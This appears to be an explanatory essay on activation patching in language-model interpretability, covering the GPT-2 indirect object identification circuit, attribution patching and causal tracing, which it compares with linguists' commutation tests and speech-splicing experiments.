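To test whether f1 uses what it receives from f0, the researcher uses the corrupted input for x3 and the clean input for the other three. Replacing f0's whole output would also change x1, so the test could not separate f0's influence on f1 from f0's direct contribution to the output.

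Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this method to test an existing explanation of induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen before. For example, if "Nathan" has occurred in a text, these heads help to complete a later "N" with "athan". In the simplest explanation, an earlier head marks each token with the one before it, and the induction head attends to the token whose mark matches the current one. In a small two-layer network, the paths in that explanation accounted for only 28.2 per cent of the induction heads' effect on prediction error. Adding paths in which first-layer heads process the same few tokens raised the figure to 48.6 per cent. The simple explanation was therefore at best partial, and looking at the heads' attention would not have shown this.

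In this scheme, the number of paths doubles with every layer. GPT-2 small has about 16.8 million paths if each attention layer and each MLP counts as one layer, so researchers need a hypothesis about which paths matter.

### The circuit for indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues kept the search manageable by working backwards from the logits and, at each step, testing only connections into heads they had already found. They took the replacement activations from prompts with three different names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". Because no name is repeated, these prompts give no reason to prefer one recipient to another.

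Wang and colleagues first patched the direct path from each head to the logits. This sharply reduced the logit difference for three heads in the later layers, the name movers, which attend mainly to "Mary". To check whether these heads copy names in general, they calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a particular name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. Two other heads had the opposite effect and lowered the logit of the name they attended to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these negative name movers keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

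To find what makes the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John", Wang and colleagues patched the paths into their queries and identified four earlier heads. Replacing what these four heads sent made the name movers attend more to the first "John". Wang and colleagues called them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, John. Patching the paths into the values of the S-inhibition heads identified heads that respond to the second "John", and patching the paths into the keys of some of those heads identified the earliest part of the circuit.

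The finished circuit has 26 heads:

| Heads | Number | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first, and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to the word after the first, and send a similar signal |
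| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the last token and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Help to produce the name if a researcher disables the name movers |

Together, the heads find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other.

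Wang and colleagues also used patching to find out what information the S-inhibition heads send. The signal might identify John by name or by his place in the sentence. To separate the two, they ran the model on prompts with the first two names swapped, so that "John" was still the repeated name but first occurred where "Mary" had been. Patching the heads' outputs from these prompts into runs on the original prompts lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, which means "John" now had a slightly higher logit than "Mary". Patching in outputs from prompts with random names in the original order lowered the difference only to 2.45. The heads evidently send both kinds of information, but position matters more.

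### Three checks on the circuit

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit as a whole by knocking out groups of heads, replacing each head's activation with its average over prompts with three unrelated names. This removes information about the repeated name but keeps what the prompts have in common. They preferred this to setting activations to zero because later parts of the network may rely on a head's average output.

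The first check, faithfulness, compares the circuit with the whole model. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads outside the circuit, the logit difference fell by 0.46 from the whole model's 3.56, so the circuit alone achieved 87 per cent of the original difference.

A faithful circuit can still omit part of the mechanism. If a network has two identical circuits and either is enough to produce the answer, a researcher who finds only one will still measure it as perfectly faithful. To check for completeness, researchers therefore remove the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then compare their performance. If the circuit is complete, the two should perform about equally well whichever of its heads are removed.

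A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a few. When they removed heads at random or one class at a time, the circuit and the model stayed close. But the circuit failed a harder test, in which they searched for the subsets that separated the two most and found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues usually could not explain why those heads mattered together.

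The minimality test checks for the opposite mistake of including heads that do nothing for the task. For each head, Wang and colleagues looked for a group of other heads whose removal revealed that head's contribution. With its group removed, each of the 26 heads changed the logit difference by at least 1 per cent of its original value. This is a low threshold, especially since they could choose a different group for each head.

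They also tried a smaller circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup and negative name movers and a few weaker heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the whole model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's. The smaller circuit was therefore more faithful, but removing random sets or whole classes of heads more easily showed that it was incomplete.

The circuit helped to predict a mistake. Since it relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the clause in which John gives something away. GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name higher in 23 per cent of these prompts, up from 0.7 per cent without the extra sentence. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was only 0.4 per cent, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede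 that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

The circuit also leaves out the MLPs, which the researchers did not study in detail. Knocking out all the MLPs after the first layer made the model unable to do the task, so the 26 heads are not the whole mechanism. Even so, Vaidvanathan and colleagues consider the circuit the closest thing to a known correct answer in a realistic language model, and describe it as the most common benchmark for methods that locate important components.

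### Attribution patching

Running the model separately for every replacement becomes impractical in larger models. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculated in *AtP* that Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position on a 1,024-token prompt. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these replacements without carrying them out.

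It uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output would change if each number in an activation changed slightly. For denoising, the estimate is:

estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient on the corrupted run

The dot means multiplying each change by its gradient and adding the products. If an activation consists of two numbers that would change by 0.5 and −1, and their gradients are 2 and 0.3, the estimated effect is (0.5 × 2) + (−1 × 0.3) = 0.7.

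One backward pass, the same calculation used in training, gives the gradients for every activation at once. The method therefore takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. Nanda estimated that this would be about 30,000 times faster than patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy applied the same estimate to connections between components. They removed the connections with the smallest estimated effects and obtained better circuits than existing automated methods did.

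The estimate assumes that the output changes at a constant rate from the corrupted activation to the clean one. Nanda found this assumption reasonable for small changes, such as replacing the output of one head, but poor for replacing the whole residual stream. Kramár and colleagues describe two ways the estimate can make an important component look unimportant.

A gradient-based estimate can miss a large effect when an attention weight is close to its limit. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens and gives one of them a weight of 0.999. A small change in how well the query matches the key barely alters that weight, so the gradient is close to zero. A large change could still reduce the weight to 0.27, but the gradient would predict a drop of less than 0.01.

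The other occurs when a component has opposite effects through different routes. If it raises the logit difference by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later components, its total effect is 1. An estimate that gets the first effect right but overestimates the second by 10 per cent gives 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

Kramár and colleagues reduced the first problem by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the network. For the second, they repeated the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through a different layer so that the opposite effects would not always cancel. They also recommended real patching for the components with the largest estimates. This check identifies components that only seemed important, but it misses important ones whose estimates were too low. To look for those, they patched random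 groups of the remaining components.

The size of the error depends heavily on the model and on what the researcher replaces. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared estimated and real effects on indirect object identification. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006, so the estimates were practically useless. When Jafari and colleagues replaced the gradients with coefficients from a method that treats some of the network's nonlinear steps as constants, the correlation rose to 0.956 with about the same amount of computation.

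Methods that estimate single effects more accurately can still select different components for a circuit. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for circuits for indirect object identification and five other tasks in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. They used Jafari and colleagues' method and another that averages gradients at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. Of all the components that either method selected for a task, only 23 per cent appeared in both circuits. The circuits that the averaging method found for two different tasks overlapped more, at 56 per cent.

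Li and Subramani then disabled the circuits that the averaging method had found. Disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. Many of the selected components were evidently important for the models in general, so a researcher learns little about how a model does a particular task from finding them in a circuit.

### Patching newer models

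Researchers now also use these methods on tasks very different from the John and Mary example. Abdelsalam and colleagues gave four open-weight language models short Python programs whose comments or names contradicted the code, such as "odd" where the code tested for even numbers. The models' accuracy in predicting the programs' output was 39.7 percentage points lower than when the comments and names agreed with the code. The researchers then patched the residual stream between the consistent and contradictory versions.

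The effects were strongest at the changed words around layer 2, at a few intermediate tokens around layers 10 and 11, and at the last token around layers 23 to 26. Large effects at the changed words and the last token are almost inevitable, since the two inputs differ only at the changed words and the model produces its answer at the last token. The intermediate tokens are more informative. In half of the cases, at most one of them had a substantial effect, which gives researchers a specific place to look for the components that handle the contradiction.

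In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, two robot models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They altered the instructions, for example by swapping "left" and "right", and used attribution patching to estimate the effect of each layer. They measured how far the predicted movements departed from a recorded demonstration of the original task.

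Reversing directions produced some of the largest estimated effects in both models. In GR00T N1.7, naming an object that was not in the scene had almost the same effect as replacing the correct noun with a synonym. This suggests that the model relied on the images to choose the object, although the wording may have mattered less in these simple test scenes than it would elsewhere.

Wulff and Cangelosi also ran real patches on some of the layers. For GR00T N1.7, the real and estimated effects correlated at 0.946. For π0.5 the correlation was only 0.089, and for reversed directions the estimates were positive where the real effects were negative. The estimates for π0.5 are therefore poor evidence about which of its layers matter.

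## What each test replaces and what it can show

When a phonologist exchanges the "p" of "pin" for a "b", a speaker says "bin", and a listener hears a complete, natural word rather than a recording of "pin" with a "b" inserted. In activation patching, the researcher inserts part of one computation into another, so the network processes a mixture that may not arise from any prompt.

The table compares the two procedures in their simplest forms.

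| | Commutation test | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|
| What the analyst exchanges | One sound for another | A component's activation on one input for its activation on another |
| Where | One position in a word | One component, often at one token position |
| What stays the same | The other sounds of the word, as transcribed | The prompt, the weights and everything computed before the patch |
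| Who or what judges the result | A speaker of the language | A measure the researcher chooses, usually the logit difference |
| Form of the answer | Same meaning or different meaning | A number |
| Conclusion | The language distinguishes the two sounds | The output depends on that component, for these inputs |

In patching, everything the network computes before the patched component stays exactly the same as it would be without the patch. When one sound in a spoken word is replaced, the rest of the word stays the same only in the written transcription, because speakers start to form a vowel while they are still pronouncing the consonant before it. *Acoustic cues and psychological processes in the perception of natural stop consonants* (Just, Suslick and colleagues, 1978) describes a well-known example with "d". The second formant, one of the vocal tract's resonant frequencies, helps listeners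 identify a "d". In synthetic versions of the syllables "dee" and "doo", it rises from about 2,200 to 2,600 hertz at the start of "dee" but falls from about 1,200 to 700 hertz at the start of "doo". A phonologist writes the same "d" in both syllables and says that only the vowel has changed.

The two tests also give answers in different forms. An experiment that Leigh Lisker and Arthur Abramson published in 1970 helps explain why "same or different" works for speech. According to the University of Oxford's *Some Speech Perception Experiments*, they synthesized syllables in which the vocal cords began to vibrate at 37 different times, from 150 milliseconds before the consonant's release to 150 after it. Speakers of Spanish, English and Thai then identified the consonants. Their answers were nearly unanimous over long stretches of the scale and switched quickly at the boundary between two consonants.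 Listeners thus sort a continuous range of sounds into a few categories before an analyst questions them.

A logit difference has no such boundary except at zero, where the other name becomes the more likely output. A patch can shift it by 0.1 or by 3, and the researcher has to decide which shifts are large enough to matter.

Comparing the network's outputs on two prompts, without patching, is the closer counterpart of a minimal pair. If the second "John" in the example about the office becomes "Mary", GPT-2 small switches its preferred continuation from "Mary" to "John". The model therefore responds to who is giving the book, much as English speakers respond to the difference between "p" and "b". If replacing "office" with "store" doesn't change the preference, the two words resemble free variants for this task, although the logits will probably change slightly. Researchers make this kind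 of comparison when they run the clean and corrupted inputs, before they patch anything. Patching then helps them find where the network carries the difference.

### Hjelmslev's experimental commutation test

One phonological test resembles patching. In 1937 Hjelmslev proposed splicing sounds from one recording into another, for example putting the soft "ch" of German "ich" into "ach", and called this an "experimental commutation test".

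Hjelmslev hoped to use splicing to decide which sounds belong together when they never occur in the same position, a question that ordinary exchanges leave open. Other linguists grouped such sounds by phonetic similarity. His theory did not allow this, because he wanted to define the units of a language by their relations to one another, not by their sound. If "ach" kept its meaning when the soft "ch" replaced its usual one, the analyst could count the two sounds as variants without judging how similar they were. The linguist Knud Togeby endorsed the proposal in 1951.

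Martinet (1946) and Fischer-Jørgensen (1949) had already objected that the listener would then have to judge the similarity instead. Fischer-Jørgensen also noted that listeners often use the surrounding sounds to identify a consonant, so a piece of tape might be heard as one consonant in its original word and another in its new one.

Hjelmslev gave up the proposal, and by 1954 he accepted that analysts must consider the sounds themselves, both when they exchange units and when they match them across positions. His colleague Uldall thought that analysts had to assume certain units were the same, and should remember that this was a hypothesis. Danish provides better evidence in only a few words of foreign origin, such as "psykologisk" and "medicin", where speakers can use either of two consonants that normally occur in different positions. These words don't help with the same sounds elsewhere.

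The first objection has a parallel in patching. Training fits the later components of a network to the activations that occur in ordinary runs. When a patch creates an unusual combination of activations, these components still produce an output, just as a listener will usually report hearing some consonant.

### Moving pieces of speech

In the 1950s, researchers began to learn how much a consonant's surroundings affect what people hear. They often studied the stop consonants, "p", "t", "k", "b", "d" and "g", which speakers make by blocking the air and releasing it. The release produces a burst, a noise that lasts a few thousandths of a second. The formants then shift for roughly a tenth of a second while the tongue and lips move into position for the vowel. Phoneticians call these shifts transitions.

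Haskins Laboratories' *Legacy*, an institutional history, describes the Pattern Playback, a machine that Franklin Cooper invented to convert pictures of sound patterns into sound. Cooper, Alvin Liberman, Pierre Delattre and others used it to place a burst of any frequency before any vowel. In 1952 they reported that listeners heard high-frequency bursts as "t" whatever the vowel. Lower bursts sounded like "k" when they were at or slightly above the vowel's second formant, and otherwise like "p". The same burst could be heard as "k" before one vowel and "p" before another.

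Transitions vary too, as "dee" and "doo" show. In 1955 Delattre, Liberman and Cooper found that the transitions that made the best "d" before seven different vowels all seemed to come from the same region, around 1,800 hertz. For "b" the best starting point was about 720 hertz, and for "g" about 3,000. The versions of "d" thus share a frequency that their transitions point back to, which an analyst could not cut out of one syllable and insert into another.

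These were simplified, artificial sounds. In experiments published in 1954, Carol Schatz cut up tape recordings of natural speech and combined the consonants with different vowels. Just and colleagues did something similar by computer in 1978. They recorded a man saying the six stops before "ah", "ee" and "oo", removed the voiced transitions, and joined each consonant either to the same vowel or to a different one. Forty students listened to 306 of these syllables and wrote down what they heard. They identified 84 per cent of the consonants correctly when the vowel was the same and 66 per cent when it was different.

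The averages hide large differences between consonants. Listeners identified "p" correctly at least 83 per cent of the time in every combination. The table gives the results for "k".

| Vowel that originally followed the "k" | Heard as "k" before "ah" | Heard as "k" before "ee" | Heard as "k" before "oo" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ah" | 97% | 47% | 76% |
| "ee" | 40% | 100% | 18% |
| "oo" | 98% | 82% | 99% |

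Listeners recognized a "k" taken from "kee" almost perfectly before "ee", but no more often than chance before "oo", where they were more likely to hear a "t" (34 per cent) or a "p" (31 per cent). By Hjelmslev's experimental test, this sound would count as a "k" in one syllable and usually as something else in the other, even though "key" and "coo" begin with the same phoneme in ordinary English.

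The syllables that kept the same vowel are an important control. Listeners recognized "g" before "ah" only 13 per cent of the time even when it came from a "gah". The researchers had removed an unusually long transition from that syllable, so most of the errors must have come from the cutting and not from a change of vowel. Patching has a simpler control. Replacing an activation with the one from an identical run should not change the output.

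Fischer-Jørgensen tested the parts of a consonant separately. She began cutting tape herself in the 1950s and mentioned some of the results in a 1956 paper on the commutation test. *Perceptual Studies of Danish Stop Consonants* gives the full account, which covers 592 test items made from her own recordings of Danish words. She removed or exchanged bursts, transitions and aspiration, but unlike Schatz she always kept the vowel the same. About 20 phoneticians and dialectologists listened to each set of recordings.

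When she removed only the burst from words beginning with "b", "d" or "g", listeners still heard one of these consonants 86 per cent of the time before "a", but only about half the time before "i" and "u". Removing only the transition reversed the pattern, with listeners hearing one of the consonants 42 per cent of the time before "a" and over 90 per cent of the time before "i" and "u". It would therefore be misleading to call either part *the* cue for these consonants.

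Other exchanges tested what distinguishes the Danish series "p, t, k" from "b, d, g". Exchanging the bursts of the two series made little difference. But when Fischer-Jørgensen replaced the transition of a "b", "d" or "g" with aspiration, 99 per cent of the answers were "p", "t" or "k". After the reverse exchange, all the answers were "b", "d" or "g". In these words, listeners evidently distinguished the two series by the aspiration.

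The results could also depend on exactly where Fischer-Jørgensen made the cut. In one case she removed the aspiration from a word beginning with "ka" but kept the burst, and 52 per cent of the answers were still "p", "t" or "k". When she cut ten milliseconds earlier, this rose to 95 per cent. She attributed the difference to a slightly breathy start to the vowel, which the earlier cut left in place. She had only one to three examples of each change, all in one person's voice, so the exact percentages may not apply to Danish in general. They do show that a cut intended to remove the aspiration can leave a trace of it.

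A cut segment can also include too much of the recording. In 1974 Ronald Cole and Brian Scott moved the beginnings of "b", "d" and "g" syllables between "ee" and "oo". Listeners generally still recognized "b" and "d", but when the "g" of "gee" was placed before "oo", they heard it as "b" 90 per cent of the time. Cole and Scott concluded that people may recognize stops by features that stay the same before different vowels.

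Michael Dorman, Michael Studdert-Kennedy and Lawrence Raphael disagreed with Cole and Scott in Haskins Laboratories' *Speech Research* (1976). They argued that Cole and Scott might have moved whole whispered syllables rather than consonants, because the pieces included the aspiration after the burst, which carries information about the next vowel. Another group had found that listeners could often identify the vowel from such fragments of "p", "t" and "k".

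Dorman and colleagues therefore moved only the bursts, using nine vowels. The bursts of "b" and "d" had much the same effect before all nine, which partly supports Cole and Scott. But a cue can be the same in every syllable and still contribute little to what people hear. The burst contributed significantly to recognition in only one of 27 syllables from one speaker, and in 13 of 27 from another. The transition tended to matter less where the burst mattered more.

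In all these experiments, listeners reported which consonant they heard. In work published in 1984, D. H. Whalen also measured how long they took to answer. He combined the hissing noise of "s" or "sh" with transitions that belonged to the other consonant. Listeners usually heard the consonant that matched the noise, so by the standard of a commutation test the transitions made no difference. But they responded more slowly than when the noise and transitions matched, even when they only had to name the vowel. Whalen found much the same when he exchanged the bursts of "p" and "k" between syllables with "a" and "u".

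*Lexical Influence in Phonetic Decision Making* (McQueen, Norris and Cutler, 1999) reports five further experiments with spliced words and invented words, in which listeners again did worse when the cues did not match. People therefore process differences that have no effect on their final answer. A "same" response in a commutation test is good evidence that a difference doesn't distinguish words, but poor evidence that listeners ignore it.

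### An inventory of contrasts and a mechanism

The commutation test produces an inventory of the differences that distinguish words in a language. It doesn't show the mechanism by which a listener gets from the sound wave to the word, and the same inventory entry is compatible with different mechanisms. French and Danish both distinguish "p" from "b" at the start of a word, as minimal pairs in each language show. But when Fischer-Jørgensen asked 82 Danish students to identify consonants from several languages, they usually heard French "p", "t" and "k" as "b", "d" and "g", because French speakers pronounce these consonants without the strong aspiration that Danish listeners rely on. Voicing, which separates "p" from "b" in French, played little or no part in the Danish listeners' decisions.

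The commutation test was not designed to explain perception, and phonologists knew that their inventories did not explain it. An item in the inventory need not correspond to a separate piece of sound or a separate step in the listener's mind. Liberman (1980), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalls that his group assumed speech had a separate sound for each phoneme when they tried to build a reading machine for blind people after the Second World War. The machine therefore gave each letter its own sound, but blind users could not learn to use it efficiently. In the cases he studied, Liberman found "no commutable acoustic segments of phonemic size", because a single stretch of sound carries information about a consonant and a vowel at once.

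The second assumption is also disputed. Ju and Luce (2006) describe a traditional view that listeners convert the variable sound wave into abstract units such as phonemes, and contrast it with other accounts of how people represent words. "Pin" and "bin" would be different words under any of these accounts.

Splicing and synthesis bring researchers closer to the mechanism because they separate cues that normally occur together. But they change only the sound that reaches the ear, so a spliced syllable is more like an unusual prompt than a patched activation. Researchers have to infer what happens inside the listener from the response. Liberman and his colleagues inferred that listeners recover the speaker's movements, since very different transitions can come from the same movement of the tongue. Others start from how listeners process sound. The evidence about the cues goes back some 70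 years, but according to Redford (2023), in *Acoustic Theories of Speech Perception*, researchers still dispute how far perception depends on hearing alone and how far it also draws on information about movement.

Patching lets a researcher intervene after the input has entered the system. Two explanations that predict the same output for a pair of prompts may predict different results when only one internal signal changes. Wang and colleagues used this to test whether the S-inhibition heads send information about John's name or about his position in the sentence. Researchers can also repeat an intervention exactly and measure its effect on any later component, neither of which is possible with a person listening to a tape.

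A patch can show that a component's activation matters, but not what the component computes. An activation can contain several kinds of information, just as Cole and Scott's consonants contained parts of the vowels. If moving it changes the answer, any of that information could be responsible. For example, to show that the name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues had to supplement patching by examining what these heads attend to and what they write.

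## Choosing which inputs to compare

French "pain" ("bread") and "bain" ("bath") differ only in the voicing of the first consonant. Substituting "b" for "p" shows that voicing distinguishes French words, but it doesn't show whether closing the lips matters, because speakers close their lips for both consonants. A substitution can only test features that differ between the two items compared. In activation patching, the choice of prompts therefore limits which components a researcher can find.

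### Pairs and series of words

Akamatsu uses "pain" to argue that phonologists rely too heavily on minimal pairs. He describes the French "p" as voiceless, non-nasal and bilabial (formed with both lips). Comparing "pain" with "bain" is enough to establish "voiceless", and comparing it with "main" ("hand") is enough to establish "non-nasal". For "bilabial", he compares "p" with five other voiceless consonants together, the ones that begin "fin", "teint", "sein", "Quint" and the second syllable of "machin". Speakers form each of these five in a different way, and to Akamatsu "bilabial" means only that they form "p" in none of those ways.

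He calls a contrast between two sounds a simple opposition and a contrast among three or more a multiple opposition. The alternatives a feature excludes depend on the language and the sound. In Spanish, "cama" ("bed"), "cana" ("grey hair") and "caña" ("cane") set "m" against two other nasals, so "bilabial" excludes two alternatives, not five.

Martinet used a shorter procedure. He thought it was enough in practice to compare a sound with those most like it, such as French "sh" with "s" and with the "j" of "joue". In his description of the dialect of Hauteville, in Savoy, he compared "p" with "b", "f" and "m" one at a time. Akamatsu accepts that the procedure is adequate for listing a language's phonemes, but he thinks it misleads analysts looking for neutralization, the loss in certain positions of a contrast that the language makes elsewhere.

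Akamatsu's example is Staudacher-Valliamée's 1992 analysis of Réunion Creole, a language that does not distinguish long from short consonants at the end of a word after a nasal vowel. She compared two sounds at a time and reported several separate losses of contrast among "b", "m" and their long versions, each resulting in a long "m". Akamatsu compared all the consonants in that position with all those in other positions, and grouped both kinds of "b" with "p" instead. But he also relied on his own rule about which sounds can lose a contrast, so the example does not prove that comparing sounds in pairs caused the mistake.

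Martinet commented on Akamatsu's paper before publication and still disagreed with its general argument. One objection is that every exchange involves only two sounds, so comparing three sounds takes three exchanges. Akamatsu accepts this but replies that a feature such as "bilabial" emerges only when the results are combined. Their positions are closer than the dispute suggests, since Martinet's summary cites both "f" and "t" as evidence that "p" is bilabial.

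### One prompt in several versions

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) make a similar point about prompts in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. If the two inputs are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", patching can find components that distinguish the two politicians. It cannot find components that detect a political leader or determine that the answer should be a country, because these behave the same way on both prompts.

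They also list ways to alter the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The table includes most of these, plus one that Wang and colleagues used. The last column follows from the roles of the heads in the circuit for indirect object identification.

| Names, in order | What changes | Heads that a patch could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| John, Mary, Mary | Which name occurs twice, and so both the answer and its position | Heads that detect the repeated name, S-inhibition heads, name movers |
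| Mary, John, Mary | The answer, but not its position | Name movers, and heads that signal which name is repeated |
| Mary, John, John | The position of the answer, but not the answer | S-inhibition heads, through the position they signal |
| John, Mary, Alice | No name occurs twice | Heads that detect the repeated name, S-inhibition heads |
| Alice, Bob, Alice | Both names, but not the pattern | Name movers |
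| Alice, Bob, Charlie | All the names and the pattern | All of the above |

Using three unrelated names can reveal the most heads, but it doesn't show which of the changes a head responded to. The third version needs a measure other than the normalized score, because the model ranks "Mary" higher in both runs and the gap between the runs is close to zero. None of the six versions would reveal a component that only determines that a name should come next, because it does the same thing in all of them.

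Zhang and Nanda used 500 sentences of this kind to test how much the choice matters. When they changed the second "John" to "Mary", they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. When they instead replaced only the first two names with unrelated ones, they detected all three name movers and both negative name movers, but no S-inhibition heads. This is probably because the corrupted prompt no longer contained "Mary". An S-inhibition head can steer attention away from a name but cannot supply a missing one, whereas the stored output of a name mover already contains "Mary".

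Researchers still design prompts this way. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) examines multiple-choice questions, where a model must choose an answer and also produce the symbol for it. The study used one set of corrupted prompts that changed the correct symbol and another that changed the correct content, so that patching could trace the two separately.

### Noise in place of a second prompt

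A researcher can also corrupt a prompt without writing another one. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, did this to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Their method, causal tracing, takes three runs:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle", and store the activations.
2. Run it again, but add random noise to the vectors for the tokens of "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors.
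3. Repeat the noisy run with one stored activation restored, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name.

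Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment with 145 pairs of factual prompts, replacing one name with another (such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum") instead of adding noise. They restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, as in the original method. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak hardly stood out with replaced names. Across the different numbers of layers they restored together, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. Restoring layers together also raised the peak, to between 1.4 and 1.75 times the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers separately.

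The importance of the subject's last token also depended on the measure. With replaced names and probability as the measure, the total effect at the last token was 4.33 times that at the middle tokens of the name. Switching to the logit difference reduced the ratio to 1.22. Using noise instead of replaced names, still with the logit difference, reduced it to 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger total effect. The evidence for Meng and colleagues' conclusion was therefore considerably weaker under other reasonable choices of input and measure.

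Zhang and Nanda compared the two kinds of corruption on five tasks:

| Task | Model | Noise compared with replaced tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a fact | GPT-2 XL | A peak two to five times higher with noise |
| Choosing between two names | GPT-2 small | Partly different heads, and with noise a helpful head seemed harmful |
| Completing "The war lasted from the year 1745 to 17" with a later year | GPT-2 small | Five helpful heads with each method, but only three in common |
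| Completing the documentation of a Python function | A four-layer model | Scattered results with noise, but the same two main heads |
| Arithmetic | GPT-J | Effects up to four times more concentrated with replaced numbers for addition and subtraction, and little difference for multiplication |

The arithmetic results show that noise does not always exaggerate how concentrated a mechanism is. Zhang and Nanda's main objection is that noise produces inputs unlike the model's training data, and so may disrupt the mechanism under study. They found some evidence of this in the sentences with two names. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" only reverses the roles of the two names. With noise on that token, the name movers no longer attended much more to one name than the other (0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to "John"). Restoring the S-inhibition heads' values then gave a normalized score of only 0.49,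 compared with 1.04 when the corrupted prompt was an ordinary sentence.

Zhang and Nanda also advise against using probability to measure the effect, because it can hide components that work against the correct answer. After they changed the second "John" to "Mary", the model gave the original answer an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. They counted a harmful head as detected only if patching it lowered the probability by at least 0.027, and they missed one of the two negative name movers because patching it lowered the probability by 0.022. They detected both with the logit difference, which has no lower limit and also cancels out the effect of any head that raises the logits of all names equally.

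Researchers must also choose how strong to make the noise. Meng and colleagues reported that their results held under different noise settings. But Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly weaker noise the model can still give the right answer, leaving nothing to restore. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tried nine strengths from 0.01 to 5 on GPT-2 small and found that the selected circuit changed with the strength. Which components matter may therefore depend on how much the input changes.

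### The score of a finished circuit

The inputs also affect how well a circuit seems to work. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, made small changes to the faithfulness check on which Wang and colleagues' circuit had scored 87 per cent. Taking the replacement activations from a single prompt instead of an average lowered the score, and replacing connections instead of whole heads raised it. In one version the median score was well over 100 per cent, which means the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the whole model did. The score also depended on whether the person giving something away was named first or second in the opening clause.

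Even the order of the arithmetic affected the circuit's score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The averages are 2.25 for the model and 2 for the circuit, so the circuit seems to achieve 89 per cent of the model's result. But it achieves 75 per cent on one prompt and 200 per cent on the other, which average 137.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first, whereas Miller and colleagues averaged the percentages and obtained substantially higher scores.

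Scores for individual prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. So the circuit matches the model on average, but not on many of the prompts it is supposed to explain.

Miller and colleagues used a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program rather than trained, to show why no single test is correct. At each position in a text, the model calculates the proportion of characters so far that are the letter "x". Its attention head uses the position of each character to do this. Because the positions are the same in every text of equal length, replacing this information with its counterpart from another such text changes nothing, and the connection that carries it seems irrelevant. Yet setting the information to zero makes the calculation fail.

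An earlier study counted this connection as part of the correct circuit and gave three automatic methods lower scores for missing it. All three methods compared one text with another. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit by the same kind of comparison and had the methods test individual connections, each recovered that circuit perfectly. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out positions is part of the task.

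### How many pairs, and from which population

Researchers average over many pairs to learn about a whole population of inputs, such as all sentences in which one person gives something to another. Méloux and colleagues measured how much the effect of each connection in GPT-2 small varies from pair to pair. When they used real patches on two tasks, the standard deviation was often about half the average effect. With attribution patching, which estimates effects from gradients, it often exceeded the average.

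Small differences in these averages can change which connections a researcher selects. To compare two circuits, Méloux and colleagues used the Jaccard index:

overlap = connections in both circuits / connections in at least one of them

Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new samples from the same set of pairs and searched for a circuit in each. The average overlap between circuits was 0.56, the same as for two circuits of 100 connections each that share 72 of their 128 distinct connections. The pairs were drawn with replacement, so each sample repeated some and left out about 37 per cent. Overlap was higher, at about 0.8, when they generated new datasets or paraphrased the prompts, though the figure for paraphrases omits one of the three tasks and so isn't strictly comparable with the others. Circuits in two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 were less stable than those in GPT-2 small.

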